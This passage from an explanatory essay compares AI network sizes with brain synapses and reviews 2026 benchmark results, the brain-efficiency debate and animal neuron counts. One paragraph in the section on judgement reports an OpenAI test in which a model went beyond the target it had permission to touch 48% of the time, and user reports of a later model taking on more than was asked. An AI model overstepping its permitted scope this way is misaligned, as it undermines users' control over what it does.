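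Even the highest figure in the table, 29 trillion parameters, is less than a third of the brain's 10^14 synapses. So despite the disagreement between the estimates, GPT-5.5 has fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, unless the method is wrong by more than any of these versions suggests.

### Looking facts up

A network doesn't have to store every fact it uses. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt for the network to read. Li cites work by Mallen and colleagues in which retrieval supplied obscure facts that models couldn't recall. People also look facts up in books and search engines, which we don't count as part of their brains.

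Retrieval lets a network use fewer connections but requires more computation. At two operations per parameter for each token, a network of 10 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^13 FLOP to read a 1,000-token article. A copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro performs that many operations every two seconds while writing an answer, so reading one article takes little computation, but reading a thousand articles to answer each question would be slow.

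Retrieval also works less well when it isn't clear what to search for. Someone who needs the boiling point of ethanol can look it up directly, but a doctor who has never heard of a rare disease may not think to look for it, although searching for the symptoms might help. New ideas often come from noticing that two distant subjects have something in common, as in Hinton's example of the compost heap and the atom bomb. A network that hadn't been trained on either subject would have no reason to look them up together.

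### How much does a reasoner need to know?

The amount of language a person takes in gives a rough upper limit on how much verbal knowledge human-level reasoning requires. A well-read person encounters a billion words by adulthood, or about 10^10 bits if a ten-word sentence carries 100 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a network of 5 billion parameters could store all those words verbatim, which is far more than anyone remembers. Adding the whole human genome, at 6 × 10^9 bits, would take another 3 billion parameters. The total of 8 billion is less than a ten-thousandth of the number of synapses in the brain.

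This leaves out what people learn by seeing and doing, although people blind from birth reason normally without most of that information. A network would also need more than one person's knowledge to surpass humans in general. Storing the knowledge of ten thousand specialists (an arbitrary number) would take 50 trillion parameters by the same arithmetic if they had no knowledge in common. That is half the low estimate of the number of synapses in the brain. Real specialists share a language, a basic education and much of their reading, so the true figure should be far lower.

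A more serious objection is that a network can have room for information and still be unable to use it quickly. The rules of chess fit on a page, and in principle they determine the best move in every position. But a player who knows only the rules has to calculate every consequence, while an expert recognises thousands of patterns and sees at once which moves are worth considering. A small network can partly make up for having fewer patterns by computing for longer. Nobody knows how many such patterns general intelligence needs, and we can't work it out from the genome or a count of words.

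Tests haven't yet revealed a minimum size for reasoning. By Li's figures, models with 33 billion parameters would have gained about 24 points on GPQA Diamond over a year of releases. Some of that gain may come from test questions leaking into training data, and scores will soon be too close to 100% to show further gains. The smallest models that reason well, such as VibeThinker with 1.5 billion parameters, do so in mathematics, where they need few outside facts. A harder test would give a model of that size a search engine and an unfamiliar job in law or medicine, and check whether it could work out what to look up.

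## Do animal brains and the brain's low energy use show that intelligence needs a brain's size?

Animals with more neurons in the relevant part of the brain tend to be more intelligent. This pattern holds among brains, so it doesn't show how many connections a network of a different design would need. The brain's low energy use is even weaker evidence that intelligence needs a network of the brain's size, and may help explain why the brain has so many connections.

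### Brain size and intelligence in animals

A cow's brain is over 100 times the size of a mouse's, but the cow is no smarter, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. Larger animals need more brain to control more muscle and process signals from more skin. Biologists therefore tried dividing an animal's brain weight by the weight expected for its body size. People score highest on this measure, at about 7.5, but it fails for other species. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) points out that capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, although the apes behave more flexibly.

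The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons instead, and found that primates pack them unusually densely. An owl monkey's brain has about twice the mass of a marmoset's and twice as many neurons, whereas doubling the mass of a rodent's brain adds only 60% more neurons. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a 45-kilogram brain.

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues also counted the cells in the brain of one African elephant. The brain weighed 4.6 kilograms and had 257 billion neurons, about three times as many as a human brain. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, where they may help to control the trunk or process the very low sounds that elephants make. The elephant's cortex had twice the mass of a human cortex but only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16.3 billion in a human's. The researchers think this supports the idea that people owe their abilities to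 the number of neurons in the cortex.

They had previously proposed counting the neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together. By that measure the elephant should be far more intelligent than a person, since it has 256 billion neurons and a person has about 85 billion. Counting only the cortex has a problem case too, the long-finned pilot whale. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay by the AI writer Jacob Cannell, cites an estimate of 37 billion neurons for the whale's neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. That is about twice the human number, though the human number is uncertain. Three studies cited in *The uniqueness of the human brain* found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons in the human cortex, and individuals in each study differed by a factor of two or more.

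Birds show that a brain's mass matters little. Crows and some parrots can match great apes on some mental tasks. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues studied 28 species in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) and found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A macaw's brain is the size of an unshelled walnut and a macaque's is the size of a lemon, yet the macaw has more neurons in its forebrain, the part associated with intelligent behaviour, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016). The commentary *Bird brains* suggests that flight favoured light but powerful brains.

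*NSF Workshop Report* explains that a bird's forebrain groups its neurons in clusters, while a mammal's cortex arranges them in layers. So two different layouts can produce similar abilities. But both layouts have similar numbers of neurons, as one would expect if those abilities required about that many. This somewhat supports the larger-network view, although birds and primates also both have slow cells and probably learn in much the same ways.

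The comparison between people and other apes is stronger evidence that intelligence needs a brain's size. Other great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons, while people have 86 billion in a brain of much the same design. The increase accompanied language, mathematics and science. However, a modern adult's abilities also depend on what other people have discovered and passed on over thousands of years. Herculano-Houzel believes that apes can't eat enough to support a larger brain, and that our ancestors escaped this limit by cooking. If so, the size of the human brain partly reflects how much food our ancestors could get.

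### Why the comparison doesn't extend to machines

These studies count neurons, but Hinton's argument is about the connections between them, called synapses. An elephant's cortical neurons, including their branches, are on average 10 to 40 times larger than those of other mammals, so each probably has more synapses. If a gram of cortex contains as many synapses in an elephant as in a person, the elephant's cortex has twice as many as ours, and a ranking by connections would put elephants above people.

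The ranking fails when it includes an artificial network. At 1,000 synapses per neuron, the bottom of the human range, the elephant's cortex would have 5.6 trillion connections, twice as many as Kimi K3. Yet K3 can write a computer program, which no elephant can do. K3 has the advantage of learning from text written by people, whose brains are much larger networks, but that is a difference in training, which a count of connections doesn't measure. Among artificial networks too, as DeepSeek's models showed, a larger network usually does better than a smaller one with similar training, but better training can make up for smaller size.

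### Brain size and test scores among people

Human brains share a single design, and people with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests on average. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined results from 194 groups, more than 26,000 people in total. They estimated the correlation between brain volume and IQ at 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

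Brain volume can account for about 6% of the differences in IQ, which is the square of the 0.24 correlation. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so someone whose brain is one standard deviation above average in size, larger than about 84% of brains, would be expected to score 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points above average.

Estimates of the correlation have varied widely. The first study to use modern brain scans reported 0.51, and the first analysis to combine several studies, in 2005, found 0.33. Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues lowered this to 0.24 in *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (2015), and warned against treating brain size as a direct stand-in for intelligence. Gignac and Bates argued in *Brain Volume and Intelligence* (2017) that the correlation is about 0.40 when the tests are good. The 2022 analysis found some support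 for this, with a correlation of 0.31 among healthy people who took the best tests. Its estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 across reasonable ways of choosing and combining the studies.

Even a correlation of 0.40 would account for only 16% of the variation in IQ, and brain size may not cause all of that, since good health in childhood could improve both brain growth and test scores. How brain areas are connected seems to matter too. Scientific American describes research from 2014 in which people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs.

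### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove half of a patient's cerebrum (hemispherectomy) or mainly disconnect it (hemispherotomy), usually to stop severe epilepsy. Varadkar and Tisdall (2016), in *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome*, describe six children who had this surgery between the ages of four and eight on the left hemisphere, which normally handles language. Their verbal comprehension returned to normal over the next three to eight years, but they remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words and producing sentences.

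"Normal" covers a wide range here. *The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen's encephalitis*, which probably describes the same six children, counts any verbal IQ above 70 as normal, and about 98% of people score that high. The review also cites a study of 44 patients in which 64% had stable cognitive function after surgery. But "stable" only means no worse than before the operation, and the disease may already have done harm by then.

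Some adults also do well after losing the use of most of one hemisphere. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, studied a high-functioning man six years after a stroke and surgery caused such a loss. The networks in his remaining hemisphere were more strongly connected to one another than those of 20 healthy people, which may reflect how his brain had adapted.

However, *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* notes that people with one hemisphere are worse at recognising words and faces. Studies may also miss those who are worst affected. *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect*, for example, excluded nine of 34 patients because they could not complete the brain scans.

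These patients show that a person can think and speak with about half the usual number of cortical synapses. But half of 100 trillion is 50 trillion, which is still 18 times the number of connections in K3.

### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

The second biological argument is based on the brain's low power use, about 20 watts. If evolution has made the brain nearly as efficient as physics allows, a much smaller machine might seem unable to do the same work. Testing whether the brain is that efficient requires a physical standard of efficiency.

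Landauer's limit is the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit. Erasing a bit means setting a memory cell to 0 whether it held 0 or 1 before. The cell no longer shows which it was, but the laws of physics don't allow that information simply to vanish, so it passes into the surroundings as heat. The minimum is *k* × *T* × ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero. At body temperature:

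- Energy per bit: 1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules
- Bits erased per second on 20 watts: 20 / (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21

Carlsmith used the second figure to calculate his ceiling on the brain's computing power. If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, each one uses 2 × 10^−14 joules, about 7 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. By that standard the brain looks very inefficient. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has similarly claimed that it is about a million times less efficient than physics allows.

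### Cannell's case and his critics

Cannell argues that this standard is too simple, and that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the real limit. A switch that uses only the minimum energy would fail about half the time, and he calculates that a reliable one needs about 50 times as much. A synapse also does more than flip a switch. It multiplies an incoming signal by its own strength, using a flow of charged particles, and he estimates that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 of them because a smaller flow would be too noisy. He estimates that the synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and that sending signals along the brain's wiring takes about the same, compared with the 10 watts he assumes the brain uses.

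Critics have disputed all three calculations. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil objects that a computer could recover most of the energy used to represent a bit, and would have to lose only Landauer's minimum. A digital multiplier also wouldn't need a flow of 100,000 particles, because multiplying two 8-bit numbers and discarding them erases at most 16 bits. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

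The table gives the least energy each side thinks is physically necessary, in multiples of Landauer's limit.

| Task | Cannell | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Erase one bit reliably | 50 | 1 |
| Multiply two 8-bit numbers | 300,000 | At most 16 |
| Send one bit one millimetre | 3 million | No minimum (about 20,000 in a real cable) |

The cable example came from a contest, partly funded by Cannell, to check his claims. Erdil suggested calculating how much energy an ordinary cable loses, and another participant did so for 100 metres of coaxial cable. With 1 watt going in, the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry 160 billion bits per second. Its loss per bit per millimetre is less than a hundredth of Cannell's minimum. This disproves a universal minimum, but such a cable is far too thick to connect neurons, so the example doesn't show that anyone could build a better brain-sized computer.

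Steven Byrnes rejected the theory behind Cannell's minimum. The theory treats a wire as a row of tiny tiles, each copying a bit from the one before. In a short wire on a chip, the voltage rises along the whole length almost simultaneously, so bits aren't copied from tile to tile. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, writes that the tile model is probably invalid.

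Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which lose the energy of each bit as heat, and agreed that he should say so more clearly. His claim is therefore mainly about engineering, because computers that recover that energy are possible in principle. He considers it unclear whether they will ever be practical.

The brain may still be close to the best that neurons can do. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin calculated that an axon thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres would fire constantly by accident, and the thinnest axons in the cortex are near that limit. But the accidental firing comes from the proteins that let electric charge in and out of a neuron, which chips don't use.

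One part of Cannell's case does concern the number of connections. With a fixed amount of power, a computer with more memory has to run more slowly. He thinks a large, slow memory is better for learning because a learner has to store its experience. He estimates that a lifetime of compressed sensory input and the storage capacity of the synapses are both about 10^15 bits. But most of that input is visual, and blind people do without it. The trade-off also depends on power being fixed. If the brain has so many connections because it lacks the power to run fast, a machine with a thousand times as much power may not need as many.

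Cannell also expected a language model to need slightly more than 10^14 parameters to perform about as well as people. But he based that figure on the scaling of GPT-3 and similar models, so it doesn't follow from his argument about energy.

### Energy use in brains and chips

Chips are approaching the brain's efficiency on a simple count of operations. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, multiplies the brain's synapses by an average of 0.7 pulses per second and divides by 20 watts:

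- 10^14 synapses: 10^14 × 0.7 / 20 = 3.5 trillion operations per second per watt
- 10^15 synapses: 10^15 × 0.7 / 20 = 35 trillion operations per second per watt

Most of the 170 AI chips and systems in his comparison fall below 3.5 trillion. Some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed it, and he expects the remaining gap to close within about a decade if the trend continues.

Language models already seem to use less energy per word than the brain. A brain running on 20 watts uses 6 joules per word when a person speaks 200 words a minute. Olin-Ammentorp finds that 12 language models use less than that on Nvidia chips, though the brain's figure includes the energy for everything else it does while talking.

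That result depends on serving many users at once, which a brain doesn't need to do to use little energy. Suppose that reading a network's parameters from memory takes 50 joules and the arithmetic takes half a joule per user (both numbers are illustrative). Generating a token for a single user then takes 50.5 joules. If 100 users share one reading of the parameters, each token takes 1 joule.

The brain's advantage is that it stores its connections where it uses them. The largest system in Olin-Ammentorp's comparison holds 288 gigabytes, so K3 would need at least five such systems. He estimates that the brain stores 200 to 2,000 times as much as one of them. Cannell calculates that reading 10^15 bits from memory chips 3 centimetres away takes about 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. By the same arithmetic, reading the parameters that K3 uses for one token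 takes about 1.2 joules. So on today's chips, a developer who wants to save energy has a reason to use fewer connections.

Cooling adds to the energy chips use. If cooling and other overheads added 30% (an assumed figure), a chip rated at 3.5 trillion operations per second per watt would effectively perform 2.7 trillion. But the brain also relies on the rest of the body to cool and feed it. Counting the whole body's energy use, about 100 watts, would reduce the brain's efficiency to a fifth of Olin-Ammentorp's estimate.

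The brain's energy advantage is largest in training. At 100 watts, a person uses about 22 megawatt-hours in 25 years. Olin-Ammentorp equates this with the energy used to train a network of 10 billion parameters. The planned training of A.X K2 would take about 860 megawatt-hours, as much as 39 people use in 25 years.

### Does energy efficiency matter for the number of connections?

A network with a hundredth of the brain's connections would still be smaller than a brain even if it used a megawatt. Energy matters more for how many such networks people could run. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a discussion of Cannell's essay, one participant calculates that running 250 million AIs at 20 kilowatts each would take 5 terawatts, more than the participant's figure for the world's total supply. Another reader of *Brain Efficiency* thinks the first step is an algorithm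 as capable as the brain, and doubts that hardware as efficient as the brain has to come first.

Energy could still be an obstacle if making up for missing connections took an enormous amount of computation. Looping is one of the most expensive ways to do it, since by the estimate from small looped networks K3 would need about 2,400 passes through its layers to act like a network 36 times larger. At 100 tokens per second, the power needed would be:

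- Computation: 2 × 10^13 × 2,400 ≈ 5 × 10^16 operations per second
- Power: 5 × 10^16 / (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 14,000 watts

That is about what seven electric kettles use, not counting memory and cooling. It is 700 times what a brain uses, but many companies would pay for it if looping still helped after so many passes and the network could do the work of their best scientists.

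## Have networks smaller than the brain already surpassed human general intelligence?

Networks smaller than the brain have not surpassed human general intelligence as defined here, although they outperform nearly everyone at some of the hardest things people do. In November 2026, an Anthropic model helped prove a theorem that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. An OpenAI model learns unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than a typical person. But models of the same generation fall short of professionals at work that calls for judgement, and their parameters don't retain what they learn while working.

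These models are very probably smaller than the brain in Hinton's sense. Their developers don't disclose their sizes, but the programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, costs $50 per million output tokens. That is a sixtieth of the price Erdil calculated for a network with one parameter per synapse.

### Mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI reports that the later model Astra solved 98%.

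OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48 in Tier 4, which is a reason for suspicion. However, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the 20 problems Epoch AI withheld (55%) than on the 28 OpenAI had (25%). Astra's 98% means it missed only about one problem, so it must have solved nearly all the withheld ones too. There is no human score to compare this with. Somebody solved each problem in order to write it, but probably few mathematicians could solve many outside their own field.

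The Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, allows a much clearer comparison with humans, because generations of mathematicians failed to prove it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

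The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked Alpöge's proof within a day. They put the hypothesis in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that he had proved exactly that statement, not an easier one. Several independently written programs then checked the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) ("Lean community certifies proof of the Riemann Hypothesis"). The prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

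So the proof is almost certainly correct, but it is harder to say how much of it to credit to the network. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also said that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. His account isn't independent, because he works for Anthropic, which had just sold shares to the public for the first time. The proof also came from an expert working with Claude for months, not from Claude alone, although no expert had managed it in 167 years without such help.

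According to the commentator Zvi in *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The original was more than 200 times as long as necessary, and no human would have had time to write it.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

Years of study improve a person's mathematics, and a network can study more than any person. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the coloured-grid puzzles that tiny looped networks attempted, is designed to remove that advantage. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, such as a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to find out by experiment what each action does, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it.

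In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports testing about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for experience with puzzles. People could solve every game, though not every player necessarily finished every level. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the players who finished it.

Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory. In the second set-up, at its maximum reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could solve the games.

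This is the best evidence so far for Hinton's view that a trained network can learn well from a few examples. Although a network needs vastly more text than a child does to learn a language, Astra needed less experience than a typical adult to learn these games. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because ARC Prize released some of the games in March and a developer could use them to practise. But the people in the study had presumably played other games too. ARC Prize itself cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

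### The network or the system around it?

A language model can't play a game by itself. A program called a harness sends it the state of the game and carries out the moves it chooses. ARC Prize used two:

- **Standard harness.** The model can carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. Every developer's model gets the same treatment.
- **Provider Adapter.** The program also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

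The choice of harness made more difference than how much Astra reasoned.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning off than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats this as evidence that the scaffolding was responsible for the improvement. It also points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI had already shown how much the settings matter for Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

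TNW's headline understates the network's contribution. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games and only keeps the system from discarding its reasoning, all of which came from Astra's own parameters. The people in the study also remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so testing Astra with the adapter arguably matches their conditions more closely.

But the 62.7% also partly reflects a real weakness. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where it has to decide for itself what to write down. A person with a poor memory and a notebook can learn to do that. Astra wrote compact notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned sequence of changes to two mechanisms, but still lost a good deal of information.

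ARC Prize also tried a harness that let Astra write and run programs. For the maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, model the patrols and compare its predictions with what happened. The human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so that result reflects the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### How long a task can a model finish?

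METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of task that a model can complete. Its method, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), has three steps:

1. People with relevant expertise do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. A model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed, and reads off the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This is its 50% time horizon.

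METR updated its results on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A model that succeeds at week-long tasks only half the time is not reliable enough to work unsupervised for a week. The tasks it can do reliably are much shorter. Suppose a model succeeds at half of 40-hour tasks, and each doubling of a task's length halves its odds of success (an illustrative figure). Its odds on 10-hour tasks would then be 4 to 1, an 80% success rate.

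- 80% success means odds of 4 to 1, so the task can last 40 / 4 = 10 hours.
- 99% success means odds of 99 to 1, so the task can last 40 / 99 hours, or about 24 minutes.

The growth of the time horizon also depends on how task difficulty rises with the time humans need. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress was less impressive than it looked, but this doesn't explain away later progress, since difficulty rises almost steadily beyond 30 minutes.

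The measure has reached its upper limit because METR can locate the 50% point only if it has tasks that the model often fails. When a model finishes nearly every task in the set, METR has to extrapolate the curve beyond the data. METR has now added much longer tasks, but the time a person would need for them is partly estimated, and hiring enough experts to spend weeks on each one is expensive. METR's account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure".

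The figures are lower for real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents (models that carry out a series of steps on their own) complete the company's research tasks without help.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Under the odds assumed above, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed at 93% of three-hour tasks, twice the October figure. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs trained models.

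Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. Benchmark tasks must be ones a computer can mark, so they leave out much of the messiness of ordinary work. He adds that at 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. His argument is a good reason not to take "a working week" literally, but a weaker reason to think progress is slow, because the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

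### Work that needs judgement

The METR update also included tasks without a checkable answer. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Epoch AI found something similar when it tried six models on work that its own employees do. None of the models, including the two that lead its index of overall ability, met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Both METR and Epoch AI employ specialists, so these results don't show that the models are less capable than an average adult, who would probably also fail to design a useful AI test. The same models are far better than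 the average adult at mathematics, but general intelligence in the strong sense requires them to match specialists in other fields too.

The way developers train models helps explain the difference. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can check the answer by verifying a proof or running a program. It is much harder when success is ill-defined or takes months to become clear, as with choosing a research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

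Users notice the gap as well. In the review *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and often takes on more than the user asked for. In September, OpenAI had reported progress on that last fault. It gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Either the problem returned in the later version or the test missed the kind of overreach that annoys users.

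A model with poor judgement can still be very useful to people with good judgement. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study claiming that AI may have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That speedup would be remarkable, but it would come from the models and Anthropic's researchers working together.

### Learning that lasts

An employee still remembers on Friday what they learned on Monday, but a model's parameters stay fixed after training. A new copy of Astra therefore starts without what earlier copies learned about games, unless a program supplies their notes.

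Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, says researchers still have to solve problems including continual learning, memory over long tasks and more consistent reasoning, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The problems he names do not include a lack of connections, and he still expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2028 or 2029.

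Better notes might be enough. Astra's 99.9% shows that a system can remember everything it needs for one game without changing its parameters. But its much lower score in the standard harness shows how much a model can lose, even within a single game, when it depends on its own notes. A manager who has run a factory for ten years relies on much that was never written down, such as a sense of which machine is about to fail. Nobody has shown that a written record can substitute for that kind of experience.

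If it can't, developers will have to find a way to change a model's parameters after release. They could retrain a separate copy for each customer, but the copies would differ, and developers could no longer combine what the copies learn simply by averaging their changes.

### Has general intelligence arrived?

Some people who build or sell AI think so. After the launch of Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said more cautiously, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Their companies also profit if customers believe them. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, outside researchers object that Astra's best scores depend on heavily optimised prompting.

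NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis prompted Elon Musk to say that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun responded with examples of what machines can't do. He wrote that no car can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, even though car companies have billions of hours of recordings and most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He also wrote that no robot can do what an eight-year-old does without training.

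NDTV quotes two replies to LeCun that are partly convincing. A 17-year-old has had 17 years of practice at seeing and moving before the first driving lesson, and driverless cars already carry paying passengers. But networks still fall short of a child's ability to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. Some of a robot's difficulties are with its motors and hands, and these don't count here because general intelligence is defined by cognitive tasks. However, working out how to pack a car or move a sofa round a corner is partly a cognitive task, so LeCun's examples do count to some extent against the networks.

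ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It regards Astra as a major advance but doesn't claim that Astra meets this definition, because ARC Prize's games are much simpler than the real world. Astra partly meets Marcus's standard, which is flexible and reliable reasoning about unfamiliar situations. It is flexible in unfamiliar games, much more so than the chatbots he criticised in 2023, but it isn't yet reliable at unfamiliar work.

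People who define AGI by breadth alone can reasonably say it is here, since one network can write programs, discuss law and prove theorems better than most adults. But Hinton's argument depends on a network surpassing people in general, and the failures at judgement and lasting learning are too large to be minor exceptions.

### Is a system of many copies still smaller than a brain?

Many of the best results come from systems that run for hours, use other programs or divide the work among several copies of a network. Such a system can perform far more operations than one copy writing one answer. The number of operations can be estimated from OpenAI's figures for its own researchers.

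At list prices, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day in October, while those of a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Suppose that the $23,000 was all spent on output tokens from Astra, at $50 per million. OpenAI hasn't published how many parameters Astra uses per token, so suppose also that it uses 104 billion, as Kimi K3 does.

- Tokens: 23,000 / 50 = 460 million a day
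- Operations: 4.6 × 10^8 × 2 × 1.04 × 10^11 ≈ 10^20 FLOP a day
- Average speed: 10^20 / 86,400 seconds ≈ 10^15 FLOP/s

That equals Carlsmith's middle estimate for one brain. The median researcher's agents would perform about a tenth as many operations. Input tokens cost $10 per million, so the same budget spent entirely on reading instead of writing would buy five times as many tokens and about five brains' worth of operations. A network with ten times as many active parameters would perform ten times as many operations in each case.

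So a heavy user's agents can perform as many operations per second as a brain, or more, while having far fewer connections. Running more copies adds no connections, because all the copies use the same parameters. Even if each copy's connections were counted separately, the copies would still have far fewer than an equal number of people. A thousand copies of K3, each writing 100 tokens a second, would also perform fewer operations than a thousand people's brains. They perform about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is as much as 20 brains, or 2% of the total for a thousand people.

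A system of a thousand copies working on one problem performs 20 times as many operations as a human brain, on Carlsmith's middle estimate, but still has only a thirty-sixth as many connections. If it outperformed one person, that would support Hinton's claim about connections, but not the broader claim that intelligence needs less computation than a brain performs.

It is harder to decide whether tools should count toward a network's size. Astra wrote a program to search for a route through a maze, and that program, which isn't part of the network, did work the network would otherwise have had to do itself. But a person might also write such a program, and we don't count a person's laptop toward the size of their brain. A fair test would give the network and the person the same tools and the same time.

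## How did forecasts based on the size of the brain turn out?

Forecasters who used the size of the brain to estimate when human-level AI would arrive were fairly good at predicting computing power, but much worse at predicting what people would know how to do with it. Hans Moravec's estimate of about 2010 was too early. Ajeya Cotra's far more elaborate forecast of 2052 now looks too late to many forecasters, mainly because she assumed that algorithms would improve slowly.

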